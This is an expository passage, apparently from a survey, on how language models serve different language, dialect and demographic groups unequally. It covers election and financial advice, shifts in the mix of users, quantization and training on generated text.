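Some gaps between languages have nearly disappeared in recent models, and some older gaps were partly due to errors in the tests. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) corrected a mathematics test in eleven languages and the rule a program used to find the final number in each answer. Before the corrections, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.6 percent in English and 82.4 percent in French. Afterwards it scored 99.6 and 98.8 percent, which reduced the gap from 15.2 points to 0.8. The French score would have been 90.4 percent with only the questions corrected and 91.2 percent with only the rule corrected.

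After the corrections, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at least 98.8 percent in every language, including Swahili and Telugu. Some smaller models still had a gap between languages. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, scored 99.6 percent in English but 79.6 percent in Swahili.

The strongest models show a similar result on harder questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) compared Persian and English versions of questions in electrical and computer engineering. The English advantage ranged from −0.2 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 2.5 points for Grok 4, and the difference across all four models was not statistically significant. Grok 4's English advantage could still be as large as 6 points. Many individual answers changed with the language, but about as many became right as became wrong, so the average changed little. A student with one particular question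 could still have gotten a better answer in the other language.

Refusals have become rare too, at least for medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) counted how often four models explicitly declined to answer in nine languages. GPT-4o, released in 2024, refused 0.44 percent of questions overall, 1.5 percent in Swahili and 2.0 percent in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent overall, and Gemini-3-Flash never refused. The smallest rate above zero in any language was 0.25 percent, which suggests about 400 questions per language, so the Zulu figure probably represents only about eight refusals.

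Much larger gaps remain where a good answer depends on current local rules. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, tested the default models of six free chatbots with web search switched on (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). For each of ten US states, ISD prepared 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions based on disputed or false claims. It asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, producing 2,400 answers.

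On the ordinary questions, 71 percent of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55 percent of Spanish answers. Outdated or false information appeared in 12 percent of English answers and 18 percent of Spanish ones, so about ten points of the 16-point gap came from answers that were correct at their core but incomplete. Some left out a deadline, or the option of casting a provisional ballot when a voter doesn't have the required identification. Such omissions can keep someone from voting even if every sentence in the answer is true.

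All six models did worse in Spanish, but by very different amounts. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 89 to 82 percent, DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 64 to 40 percent and Meta's Muse Spark's from 61 to 38 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the second most accurate in English, with 84 percent, but also lost more than 20 points, so a good English score did not reliably mean a small gap.

The leading questions produced almost no gap between English and Spanish. The models refuted the false or misleading claim in 91 percent of English answers and 89 percent of Spanish ones, and agreed with it in 1 percent of English answers and 2 percent of Spanish ones. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that the media have covered many of these claims extensively, so models have plenty of fact-checks to draw on.

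It is less clear why ordinary questions were harder in Spanish. According to ISD, De la Fuente suggested in an interview that fewer sources are available in Spanish, but the models cited about the same mix of government, news and other sources in both languages. Failing to search may partly explain the gap, since only about a third of answers without any citation were complete, and fewer than one in ten in Spanish. Exam questions, by contrast, usually contain everything needed to answer them, which may be why the Persian exams showed so little difference.

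The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers ran each prompt only once, chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces rather than the apps that voters use. They did check whether they had judged both languages consistently by comparing 300 answers side by side, chosen from the questions where their English and Spanish ratings differed most.

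### Different advice where no answer is simply right

Many people ask chatbots for advice on money or health. Gaps in advice are harder to judge than gaps in accuracy, because different people can need different answers. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, collected 31,734 answers from GPT-4o to a fixed request for financial advice. The invented users varied in gender, age, education, employment, caste and place of residence. GPT-4o also estimated each user's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following the advice. Mahajan called the sum of these three amounts "total resources".

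In the part of the study that left out caste and district, men's total resources after the advice averaged 386,900 rupees, 46.8 percent more than women's 263,600. But the model's assumed starting amounts were already higher for men, at 264,700 rupees compared with 165,400, so about four fifths of the final gap existed before any advice. The model's projected gain from its advice was 122,200 rupees for men, 24 percent more than the 98,200 for women.

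A few older and richer personas also strongly influenced the averages. The median man ended with 120,000 rupees and the median woman with 100,000, a gap of 20 percent. Adding the user's district reduced the gap in means to 7.9 percent, but the gap in medians fell only to 15.4 percent. Mahajan interprets the smaller gap in means as a sign that the model relies more on gender when it lacks geographic information. Age is another possible explanation, because the gender gap grew with age and the personas in the district test all appear to have been 25 or younger, while those in the first test were up to 70.

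Caste also affected the model's final estimates. They were 72,600 rupees lower for people from Other Backward Classes, an official category of disadvantaged castes, than for otherwise identical people in the "General" category, and about 113,000 to 114,000 rupees lower for people from Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. When the prompt didn't mention caste, the estimates were close to those for the General category.

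According to a model judge, GPT-4o also steered women more often toward cautious saving, self-help groups and work from home, and men more often toward investing and starting a business. This finding depends heavily on the judge, because simple keyword counts showed little difference in topics. However, a human reviewer agreed with the judge in 97 percent of 200 cases. Paired answers for men and women had an average text similarity of 0.44 on a scale where 1 is identical, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same prompt would have been.

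Lower estimates for women are not necessarily errors, since Indian women have less money than men on average. The model's estimates for different places also closely followed the real ranking of Indian states by income. The harm comes from applying an average to an individual, because a woman with plenty of savings would be poorly served by advice that assumes she has almost none. Real users who state their income might get much more similar advice, but this experiment didn't test that. *RupeeBias* (2026) extends this kind of test to religion and disability, with 87 demographic identifiers in all.

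Health advice shows even more clearly that models should sometimes treat groups differently. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) asked six commercial models from four providers how to quit smoking. Every model named prescription medications less often to teenagers than to older users, with gaps of 32 to 67 percentage points between teenagers and adults. Part of this difference is appropriate because doctors treat minors differently. The researchers also counted how many of seven categories of facts the answers covered. Five of the six models covered fewer categories for users who presented themselves as experts than for novices, in some cases by more than one category, which is harder to defend. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found nearly the opposite for less educated users, though an answer with more facts is not necessarily more accurate.

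Names seem to have had much less influence than the biographies did. In *First-Person Fairness*, OpenAI measured how ChatGPT's answers change with the user's first name and found only small differences. The researchers looked for these differences because biases too subtle for any single user to notice could still reinforce stereotypes among hundreds of millions of users. A name is a weaker signal than a paragraph about someone's schooling and village, so small effects from names don't imply small effects from everything stored in a chatbot's memory.

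Some groups with less education may benefit more than others. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) measured how much better a party matched voters' political views when they followed a language model's recommendation. The predicted gain was 32 percent higher for people with the least formal education than for those with the most, and 43 percent higher for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. Educated and interested voters probably had less to gain because they already knew the parties' positions. The quality of the advice hardly differed between groups. Compared with an expert model, the language model was only slightly more likely to recommend a worse match to older voters.

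## What happens when the mix of users changes

Chatbots serve some groups worse than others, so their average performance can change when the mix of users changes, even if their performance for each group stays the same.

### How the users of chatbots have changed

ChatGPT's users today differ a lot from its early adopters. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) tracks its use from the launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted it. The researchers estimated the gender balance from first names. Roughly 80 percent of weekly users in early 2023 had typically male names (Harvard, 2025). Among users whose names the researchers could classify, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent in July 2025 (OpenAI, *How people are using ChatGPT*). By May 2025, adoption was growing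 more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

Users have also become older. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, by the OECD's AI team, estimates that across more than 20 countries, people aged 35 and over rose from 38 percent of visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites in February 2024 to 48 percent in February 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that in France and Czechia, this age group's share of ChatGPT messages rose by more than ten percentage points in one year.

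The OECD team's data on gender differ from OpenAI's. In the OECD data, men still use chatbots at a higher rate than women in most countries, and the gap widened again in 2026. Both could be right, because the OECD figures leave out phone apps and cover a limited set of countries, while OpenAI's cover only ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users now mainly write in a language other than English. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of users since July 2023.

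Even changes this big in a population may have little effect on a worldwide average. Suppose a chatbot got 20 percent of questions from people over 35 wrong, and 10 percent of questions from younger people. A ten-point rise in the older group's share of questions would raise the average error rate by one percentage point. A company that enters a new market can face a much larger change at once. People aged 18 to 24 send 50 percent of the messages from India, according to Mint's *ChatGPT crosses 100 million weekly users in India*. Their share in Slovakia is only about 20 percent, according to Mikolaj's *Ako Slováci používajú umelú inteligenciu?*, a blog post based on OpenAI's data.

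The topics of conversation have changed too. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* reports that writing fell from 34.1 percent of messages in July 2024 to 21.4 percent in September 2026. These totals don't show whether new users brought different requests or old users changed their habits. If groups are defined by users' ages, only the first would be a group shift.

Estimates of such shares can depend heavily on how researchers sample the messages. Chatterji and colleagues found that requests for information rose from 14 to 24 percent of use in the year after July 2024. OpenAI's newer Signals series uses the same instructions for classifying messages but shows a smaller rise over the same months, from 16.7 to 18.3 percent. Chatterji and colleagues sampled one message from each conversation, while Signals samples a million messages a month. The demographic figures are also limited, because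 OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) relies on the ages users report and on guesses from first names, and it leaves out accounts managed by organizations.

All of these sources estimate group proportions, $\pi'_g$, but not group risks.

### An experiment with real prompts

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested how well a model serves users whose prompts were not in its fine-tuning data. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with people who shared their data in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. They kept only the first prompt and answer from each of the 479,000 conversations classified as English.

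They then divided the prompts separately by time, user group and region. They split the time span into 12 equal parts, which they call "months". They grouped users by how early they joined and how many prompts they sent per day, using IP addresses as a proxy for users. They chose nine regions, including California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo. Pairing a source of training data with a different target population gave 192 settings.

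For each of the 27 sources, they fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, 81 in total. They compared each with an "oracle", a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on data that included the target population. Both models answered 100 prompts from the target population, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The loss rate is the percentage of comparisons that the oracle won.

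They also measured how similar the prompts in the two populations were, using a score called MAUVE. It compares how often different kinds of text occur in two collections, and a value near 1 means that they are very alike. Two random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96. The table shows the averages, with outcomes in percent from the point of view of the model that lacked the target data (they add up to slightly less than 100):

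| Change | MAUVE | Lost | Tied | Won | Oracle's data from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later month | 0.54 | 44.4 | 15.9 | 37.1 | Partly |
| Other user group | 0.61 | 87.2 | 9.3 | 1.8 | Entirely |
| Other region | 0.05 | 88.2 | 8.8 | 1.0 | Entirely |

In these averages, the size of the change in prompts doesn't predict the loss rate. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different months, but the loss rate for user groups was twice as high. It was almost as high as the rate for regions, whose prompts had very little in common.

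Similarity was more informative when the researchers compared settings of the same kind. As the gap between training and testing grew from one month to many, the prompts became less similar and the loss rate tended to rise. Among regions, the average loss rate was 88 percent, but a model trained on prompts from Tokyo lost 77 percent of its comparisons on prompts from California, where the MAUVE score was 0.54. Across months, the same score went with a loss rate of only 44 percent.

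### Why the loss rates are hard to compare

The oracle had a smaller advantage in the tests across months than in those across user groups and regions, so the results don't show that a model copes much better with next month's prompts than with somebody else's. To test on month 5, Seegmiller and Preum trained the oracle on a random sample from months 0 to 5 and the other model on a sample of the same size from, for example, months 0 to 2. Only about a sixth of the oracle's data came from month 5, and about half came from the same months as the other model's data. For user groups and regions, all of the oracle's data came from the target group or region, and none of the other model's did. A smaller difference in training data would probably make the answers differ less, even if months and regions mattered equally.

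Ties also make the loss rate misleading. If two models were equally good and tied 16 percent of the time, each would lose about 42 percent of comparisons, so a loss rate of 44 percent indicates almost no difference. When the judge picked a winner, it chose the oracle 54 percent of the time across months, 98 percent across user groups and 99 percent across regions.

The last two figures are surprisingly high because the competing models had the same base and were trained on the same number of answers, all written by OpenAI's models. One would expect the model without the target data to win fairly often by chance, especially on prompts that anyone might send.

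Repeated prompts may be part of the explanation. Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts and found that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes. One template, which asks for a very short reply to a message, appeared several times. The researchers kept only unique prompts, which removes exact copies but not templates with a new message filled in. They made sure no training example was also a test example, but they do not report checking for near-duplicates or keeping all of a user's prompts in the same set. An oracle could therefore have trained on almost the same request from the same person.

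This may be especially important for regions. Two of the printed examples from Massachusetts are requests for a "vividly detailed" story, and two from Pennsylvania are requests for a script about college sports. A few prolific users could supply much of a region's data. If so, the experiment partly measures how well a model has learned those users' habits. In comparisons across months, though, a template that someone used for a long time could appear in both models' training data and help both equally.

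Language may also explain some of the difference between regions. One of the prompts from Paris is in French, although the researchers meant to keep only English prompts. The printed examples aren't enough to tell how much of the difference is due to language.

Two more tests would help separate these explanations. One would keep all of each user's prompts in either the training set or the test set. The other would compare models trained on two random samples of WildChat, to measure how often a model loses when there is no shift. Seegmiller and Preum report such a baseline for MAUVE but not for the loss rate.

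Even a reliable loss rate would not measure the group-shift term, because that term requires one fixed model's risk on each group, while the experiment compares two models on the same group. The experiment measures how often training on a group's own prompts leads to a better answer, but not how much better. The paper's abstract calls the average loss rate of 73 percent a performance drop, but a model could lose 73 percent of comparisons with answers that are only slightly worse.

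The experiment also tests an extreme case, in which all the users come from a group that was absent from the training data. A general chatbot learns from many groups at once, and its mix of users usually changes less. The results are most relevant to a small model that a company fine-tunes on one group of customers and then offers to another. They are a good reason to test such a model on the new customers' prompts before release, but not a reliable estimate of how much worse it will perform.

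### When poor service drives users away

The mix of users can also change because of the model itself. People who get bad answers may stop using a service, and developers who retrain on its data then have fewer examples from them. This can widen the performance gap between groups, which Hashimoto and colleagues call "disparity amplification".

In their model, time passes in rounds. Write $\lambda_g^{(t)}$ for the expected number of users from group $g$ in round $t$, $b_g$ for the number of new users who join each round, and $\nu(R_g)$ for the fraction of existing users who stay when the group's risk is $R_g$. This fraction falls as the risk rises. Then

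$$\lambda_g^{(t+1)} = \lambda_g^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_g^{(t)}\big) + b_g, \qquad \pi_g^{(t+1)} = \frac{\lambda_g^{(t+1)}}{\sum_h \lambda_h^{(t+1)}}$$

In each round, the developers retrain the model by ERM on the current users, which determines the new risks.

We can run this on the toy problem from the beginning, where one number has to serve both group A, with the value 1, and group B, with the value −1. As in one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, let the fraction who stay be $\nu(R) = e^{-R}$. Suppose that 1,000 new users join each group in every round and that group A starts with 55 percent of 3,000 users:

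| Round | Users in A | Users in B | B's share | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,650 | 1,350 | 45% | 0.81 | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 2,120 | 1,300 | 38% | 0.58 | 1.54 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 3,540 | 1,120 | 24% | 0.23 | 2.30 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 7,580 | 1,050 | 12% | 0.06 | 3.09 | 0.43 |

Group B still has 1,050 users after 30 rounds because new ones keep arriving, but hardly any of them stay. Its share falls mainly because group A's users stay and accumulate. Meanwhile, the average loss drops by more than half and the total number of users almost triples. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) likewise points out that overall accuracy can improve in Hashimoto and colleagues' model because the group with falling accuracy makes up a shrinking share of users.

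The outcome depends on how users react. If the fraction who stay is $\nu(R) = e^{-R}$, an exactly even split lasts forever, but any small departure grows by about 10 percent per round. If the fraction were $e^{-2R}$ instead, the starting mix in the table would drift back toward an even split. So many people would leave each round that the newcomers, who join both groups in equal numbers, would dominate the mix.

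The loop can start even when the groups are equal. Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that initially worked well for two groups of the same size. Random differences between samples eventually left one group with slightly fewer users, and retraining then favored the other. In most runs, the classifier's accuracy on the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

To get more realistic numbers, they built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets, with different shares of African-American English and Standard American English. They paid 1,000 people to retype tweets in one of the two dialects using one of these systems. Afterwards, each person rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the mix of users would change over time. The median retention for African-American English was 0.7 with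 ordinary training and 0.85 with an alternative that gives more weight to high losses.

This is weak evidence for the first link in the loop, from poor service to users leaving. The participants were assigned a dialect that may not have been their own, and saying you would keep using a system is different from doing so. The later links were simulated because a full online experiment would have cost too much.

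### Whether chatbots could enter this loop

The usage data give no sign that speakers of smaller languages are disappearing from ChatGPT as a whole, since the shares of Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have risen. This doesn't rule out the loop, because new users can replace those who leave. In the simulation, group B barely shrank although most of its members left. OpenAI's comparison also includes only languages with at least a million users in June 2026, so it could be missing a language whose speakers had mostly stopped using ChatGPT.

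A group's falling share of requests does not prove that the group gets poor service. Coding help has fallen to 4.6 percent of ChatGPT requests, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). But the data exclude Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) suggests that technical work is moving there. Some programmers may have left the data because they found a better tool.

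The last link, from fewer users to worse training, is also less direct for chatbots than in Hashimoto and colleagues' model. Developers choose their training data, and can give a language a larger share of it than its speakers' share of messages. They may also add text written by models, which can create a separate feedback loop. The risk that losing users will worsen training is probably greater for a small company that regularly fine-tunes on its own customers' prompts and ratings.

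To detect the loop, a company would have to follow people who joined at the same time, compare how many in each group stay, and check whether those who got bad answers leave sooner. OpenAI reports that users send 50 percent more messages per day six months after signing up than they did at first. That is an average over all groups, so it could rise even if one group's members were leaving.

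## How post-training, compression and synthetic data affect groups unequally

A chatbot can also get worse for a group whose share of users stays the same, because developers keep changing the model. They tune it, compress it, train it on text that models wrote, and eventually replace it. If the mix of users is constant, average risk changes only when risk changes within groups. As with the speech recognizer, the average can hide a rise in risk for one group.

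### Instruction tuning and English dialects

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine open models at different stages of training. All nine have 7 billion parameters and are versions of Llama 2 or Mistral, so they are small and old by current standards.

One test used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other guesses it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The model had to guess the word from a transcript that ended just before the right answer. Before any tuning, the Llama model guessed about 5 percent of the words and the Mistral model about 8 percent, with little difference between dialects. The table shows how many percentage points two versions of Mistral gained from instruction tuning:

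| Tuned model | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +15.2 | +20.3 | +29.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +20.3 | +27.9 | +36.3 |

Accuracy rose for all three groups, but the largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1 points. Preference training then had a much smaller effect, though in one model it significantly raised accuracy for American English again.

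Part of the gap may have existed before tuning. A model that gets only 8 percent of the words right can't have a gap of more than about 8 points, so the untuned models' nearly equal scores across dialects are weak evidence of how well they handled each one.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Elle gave nine untuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and African-American English. The average loss per token was 0.56 higher for African-American English, so the models gave a typical token a probability about 43 percent lower.

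Elle also compared the gradients of these texts. A text's gradient, $g$, describes how the model's loss on that text responds to small changes in its weights. If developers train for one small step of size $\eta$ on text $A$, the loss on text $B$ changes by about

$$-\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$$

so training on $A$ helps with $B$ most when the two gradients point in similar directions. The average similarity was 0.57 for unrelated problems in Standard American English but only 0.35 for the two dialect versions of the same problem, where 1 means the same direction. Deleting 15 percent of a problem's characters had about the same effect as changing its dialect.

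Both values are positive, so training on standard English should also help with African-American English, but perhaps by less. This would fit Ryan and colleagues' finding that everyone gained but Americans gained most. This explanation is only a possibility, because Elle trained no models and the similarity measure ignores the gradients' lengths. The unrelated problems also came from the same benchmark, so shared phrasing could have made their gradients more alike.

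### Reward models and preference training

For preference training, developers often use a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Its predictions depend on who rated the training examples, but *Rejected Dialects* (2025) points out that there is little public information about these raters. Elle's *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting the models to take a group's perspective was not enough to fix this.

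A biased reward model doesn't always produce an equally biased chatbot. Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model used to train the chat model Starling on 554 opinionated questions about countries. On average, it rated 99.4 percent of other countries lower than the United States, but Starling itself did not seem to have acquired this bias. But on 245 separate survey questions, all the tuning procedures they tested moved the models' answers closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria.

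*The Dialect Tax* also tested ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once with the problem worded in each dialect. Eight of the ten gave significantly different average scores for the two wordings, but the differences were small and depended on the task. Scores tended to be higher with the standard wording for algorithm problems and with the African-American wording for logic and planning.

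Even a consistent penalty of this kind might do little harm, because preference training compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model subtracts 0.4 points whenever the prompt is in African-American English. A good answer then scores 2.6 instead of 3, and a bad one 0.6 instead of 1, so the good answer is still ahead by 2 points. The reward model would do more harm if it were worse at distinguishing good answers from bad ones when the prompt is in that dialect. Elle's test doesn't measure this, since it uses only one answer per problem.

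Safety training might also raise refusal rates more for some users than for others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models refused less educated foreign users more often, which is consistent with this. But they tested finished models, so their results can't show which stage of training was responsible.

### Storing weights at lower precision

Developers usually store a model's weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantization rounds them to fewer bits, so that the model needs less memory and can run on cheaper hardware. The simplest method for $N$ bits divides all the weights in a matrix $W$ by a step size

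$$\Delta = \frac{\max |W|}{2^{N-1} - 1}$$

and rounds the results to whole numbers. With 4 bits and a largest weight of 0.7, the step size is 0.1, so a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. If the matrix also contains a single weight of 7, the step size is 1 and the weight of 0.34 becomes 0. Better methods use a separate step size for each column or for each block of, say, 128 weights. Some also run sample text through the model to reduce the most damaging errors. The sample text is often English, which might make the errors larger for other languages.

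Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, tested four models with 8 to 103 billion parameters. The table shows how scores for the two Command models changed, in percent of the original score, averaged over tests of knowledge, translation and answering in the requested language:

| Model | Storage | German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese | Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean |
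|---|---|---|---|
| 103 billion | 8 bits | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 103 billion | 4 bits, step size per block | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| 103 billion | 4 bits, step size per column | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| 35 billion | 4 bits, step size per block | −0.4 | −1.5 |

The performance loss was negligible for both sets of languages at 8 bits, but at 4 bits it was usually larger for languages in non-Latin scripts. Script may not be the reason, because all the Latin-script languages tested are also related European languages with plenty of text online.

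The losses in mathematics were larger but less consistent. With 4 bits and a step size per block, the 35-billion-parameter model's math score fell by 2.2 percent in English, 13.1 percent on average in five other languages and 17.3 percent in Chinese. The same method lowered the 103-billion-parameter model's score by 4.4 percent in English but only 3.0 percent on average in the other languages.

Marchisio and colleagues also asked native-level speakers to compare the largest model's answers to 150 difficult prompts before and after quantization. For Japanese, they report a drop of 16.0 percent with 4-bit quantization, compared with 1.7 percent on automatic tests. But the 16.0 percent is a drop in how often speakers preferred the quantized model's answers, not in the quality of the answers. The quantized model won 42 percent of comparisons, which is 16 percent less than the 50 percent expected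 if the two models were equally good.

The human ratings also don't show the same split between scripts. The quantized model won about 42 percent of comparisons in French as well, 46 percent in English, and 48 percent in Spanish and Korean. With 150 prompts per language, chance can move a win rate by several points, so these results suggest some loss overall but are too noisy to rank the languages reliably.

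Newer studies differ on how unequal the losses are. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) tested Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and found no disproportionate loss in other languages when the sample text was English. Using sample text in another language didn't significantly help that language, which is evidence against English samples as the cause of unequal losses, at least for this model and method.

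By contrast, *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) found that quantization reduced translation quality more for languages the model already translated badly. Scores for Japanese and French stayed close to the originals, while those for Zulu and less well-resourced Indian languages dropped the most.

More extreme compression also seems to increase the inequality. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) reports that compressing models to 3 bits worsened text prediction most for languages in non-Latin scripts. A small correction trained for each language recovered 70 to 83 percent of this loss for Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean. A single correction shared by all languages did almost as well on average. But the study covers only two models, and the model used to compare shared and separate corrections has just 3 billion parameters.

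*The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) likewise reports larger losses for lower-resource languages in small models meant for phones and similar devices. However, some of its scores are hard to interpret. A model with 4 billion parameters got 3.6 percent in Hindi and Yoruba on a test where random guessing would get 10 percent. The model may have failed to give answers in a usable form, in which case the score is a poor measure of how much knowledge quantization removed.

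### Training on generated text

As more online text comes from models, more of it ends up in the training data of later models. A simple example shows why this can remove small groups. Suppose a model learns each group's share of its training data exactly and then generates $M$ new examples at random according to these shares. The next model learns only from the generated examples, and so on. The chance that a group with share $q$ is missing from the first generated set is

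$$(1-q)^M$$

For a group that makes up 0.1 percent of the data, 1,000 generated examples contain one member on average, but the chance that they contain none is 37 percent. The table shows the approximate chance that a group has disappeared after several rounds of 1,000 examples each:

| Original share | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 1% | Under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
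| 10% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The models in this example have no bias against small groups, whose average share over many repetitions of the experiment would stay the same, but a group whose share falls to zero can never return.

Rare cases can disappear faster if developers make a model favor its most likely outputs, as they often do to get more coherent text. Suppose a model chooses between two options with probabilities of 90 and 10 percent. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100 percent reduces the rarer option to 1.2 percent in a single round. *Data Feedback Loops* likewise found that how bias grows over time depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training distribution.

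In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) use "model collapse" for the general process in which models get worse as they are trained on earlier models' output. Rare events disappear first, and later the outputs become so uniform that they barely resemble the original data. The researchers tested this on OPT-125m, a very small language model with 125 million parameters, by training each generation on text from the previous one.

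The measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. On real text, it was 34 for the model trained on real data and 20 to 28 points higher for later generations. When each round of training included a random 10 percent of the original data, the model got only slightly worse. These are averages over all the text, so they don't show whether any small group was still well represented.

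In the simple example, if fresh draws from the original data replaced 100 of the 1,000 generated examples in each round, a lost group could return. But in the long run, a group with a 0.1 percent share would still be missing from about two thirds of the training sets, compared with 37 percent if all the data were original. A small amount of real data can thus protect the average much better than it protects a rare group.

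*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) cites two 2024 papers, by Gerstgrasser and colleagues and by Kazdan and colleagues, as evidence that keeping enough human data can prevent or weaken collapse when models are repeatedly trained on generated text. But the amount of human data that keeps average performance good may be too little for a small group.

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, studied groups directly. In one experiment with the CelebA photographs, they trained a series of image generators on their predecessors' pictures and a series of classifiers on their predecessors' labels. Accuracy fell by 15 percent and the minority group disappeared. Since both the pictures and the labels came from earlier models, the result doesn't isolate the effect of generated pictures.

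They reduced the harm by choosing training batches that properly represented each combination of label and group. In the simple example, this would be like reserving a place for the rare group in every round. The method requires knowing each example's group, and it rebalances the data without adding real information about the rare group.

Proskurina and colleagues tested whether gender gaps grow too. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on 27,752 real biographies from 28 professions. They then had it write new biographies, trained it on them and repeated this five times. Each new biography began with the first 30 tokens of a real one, so the model wrote only about half of the text.

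After each round, the model chose each person's profession from two options. A score for the difference in accuracy between men and women in the same profession rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over the five rounds. The gap widened in favor of women among nurses and in favor of men among professors. Keeping half of the text human-written didn't prevent the gap from growing, at least in this very small model.

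The researchers argue that such gaps grow before general performance declines. Their first round supports this, because the score rose to 15.8 while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at 42 percent. But by the fifth round, MMLU accuracy had fallen to 32 percent. They also cite improving perplexity, but they measured it on each round's own training data, and a model can easily predict its own text.

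A shrinking gap can also be misleading. When the model wrote complete biographies after seeing three examples, the score rose to 18.8 in the second round but fell back to 13.5 by the fifth, partly because the model had become worse for everyone. By then, its accuracy on MMLU was 24.6 percent, about the same as random guessing, and it also recognized professions less often.

### When an update improves the average

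When a company releases a new version of a model, it may have changed the data, tuning and compression all at once. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) compared 13 model variants on 11 datasets and found that better overall performance didn't necessarily come with more equal performance across languages.

In one test, Marchisio and colleagues stored the 35-billion-parameter model's weights in 8 bits and also rounded its intermediate results to 8 bits. The average score over knowledge, translation and answering in the requested language rose in all nine languages other than English, by 1.3 percent overall, mostly because the model answered in the requested language more often. The math score stayed the same in English but fell by 5.6 percent on average in other languages. A company that checked only the average score, or only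 math in English, would have missed this loss.

Newer models have not closed the gap between dialects either. Elle tested recent models from four families, including GPT-5.5 and a smaller version of it, on math, algorithm, logic and planning problems. All four families did worse in African-American English than in Standard American English. In a separate test of nine smaller models, changing the dialect lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, while scrambling characters or translating the problems lowered it by at most 1.2 points. These results don't show whether the gap grew or shrank with each new version.

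### What developers can predict from the training data

The mix of languages in the training data would have predicted some of the changes that Ryan and colleagues found. The developers of the chat model Tülu meant its instruction-tuning data to be in English, but about 13 percent was in other languages. Tuning made Tülu better at finding answers in a passage in most of the nine languages tested. Zephyr's instruction-tuning data was 99.9 percent English, and tuning made it significantly worse on the same test in six languages.

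The clearest case was Bengali, which had only 71 of the roughly 1.3 million examples in Tülu's data and none in Zephyr's. Both models got worse in the language, by 8.2 and 9.7 percent. But on a multiple-choice reading test, neither model got significantly worse in any of the nine languages, so developers could use the counts to identify languages at risk but not to predict which tasks would be affected.

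The amount of text in a language also predicts some of the damage from quantization. Marchisio and colleagues didn't have the models' training data, so they used the amount of text in a public web collection instead. Across nine languages, this amount explained 24 percent of the variation in performance losses with 8-bit quantization and 63 percent with the coarser 4-bit method.

Such counts can't predict gaps between dialects, because they group American, Indian and Nigerian English together. Developers would need to label dialects separately in their training data, and would still have to test each one to find out how much tuning improved performance on it.

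## Measuring and detecting group gaps when the output is open-ended

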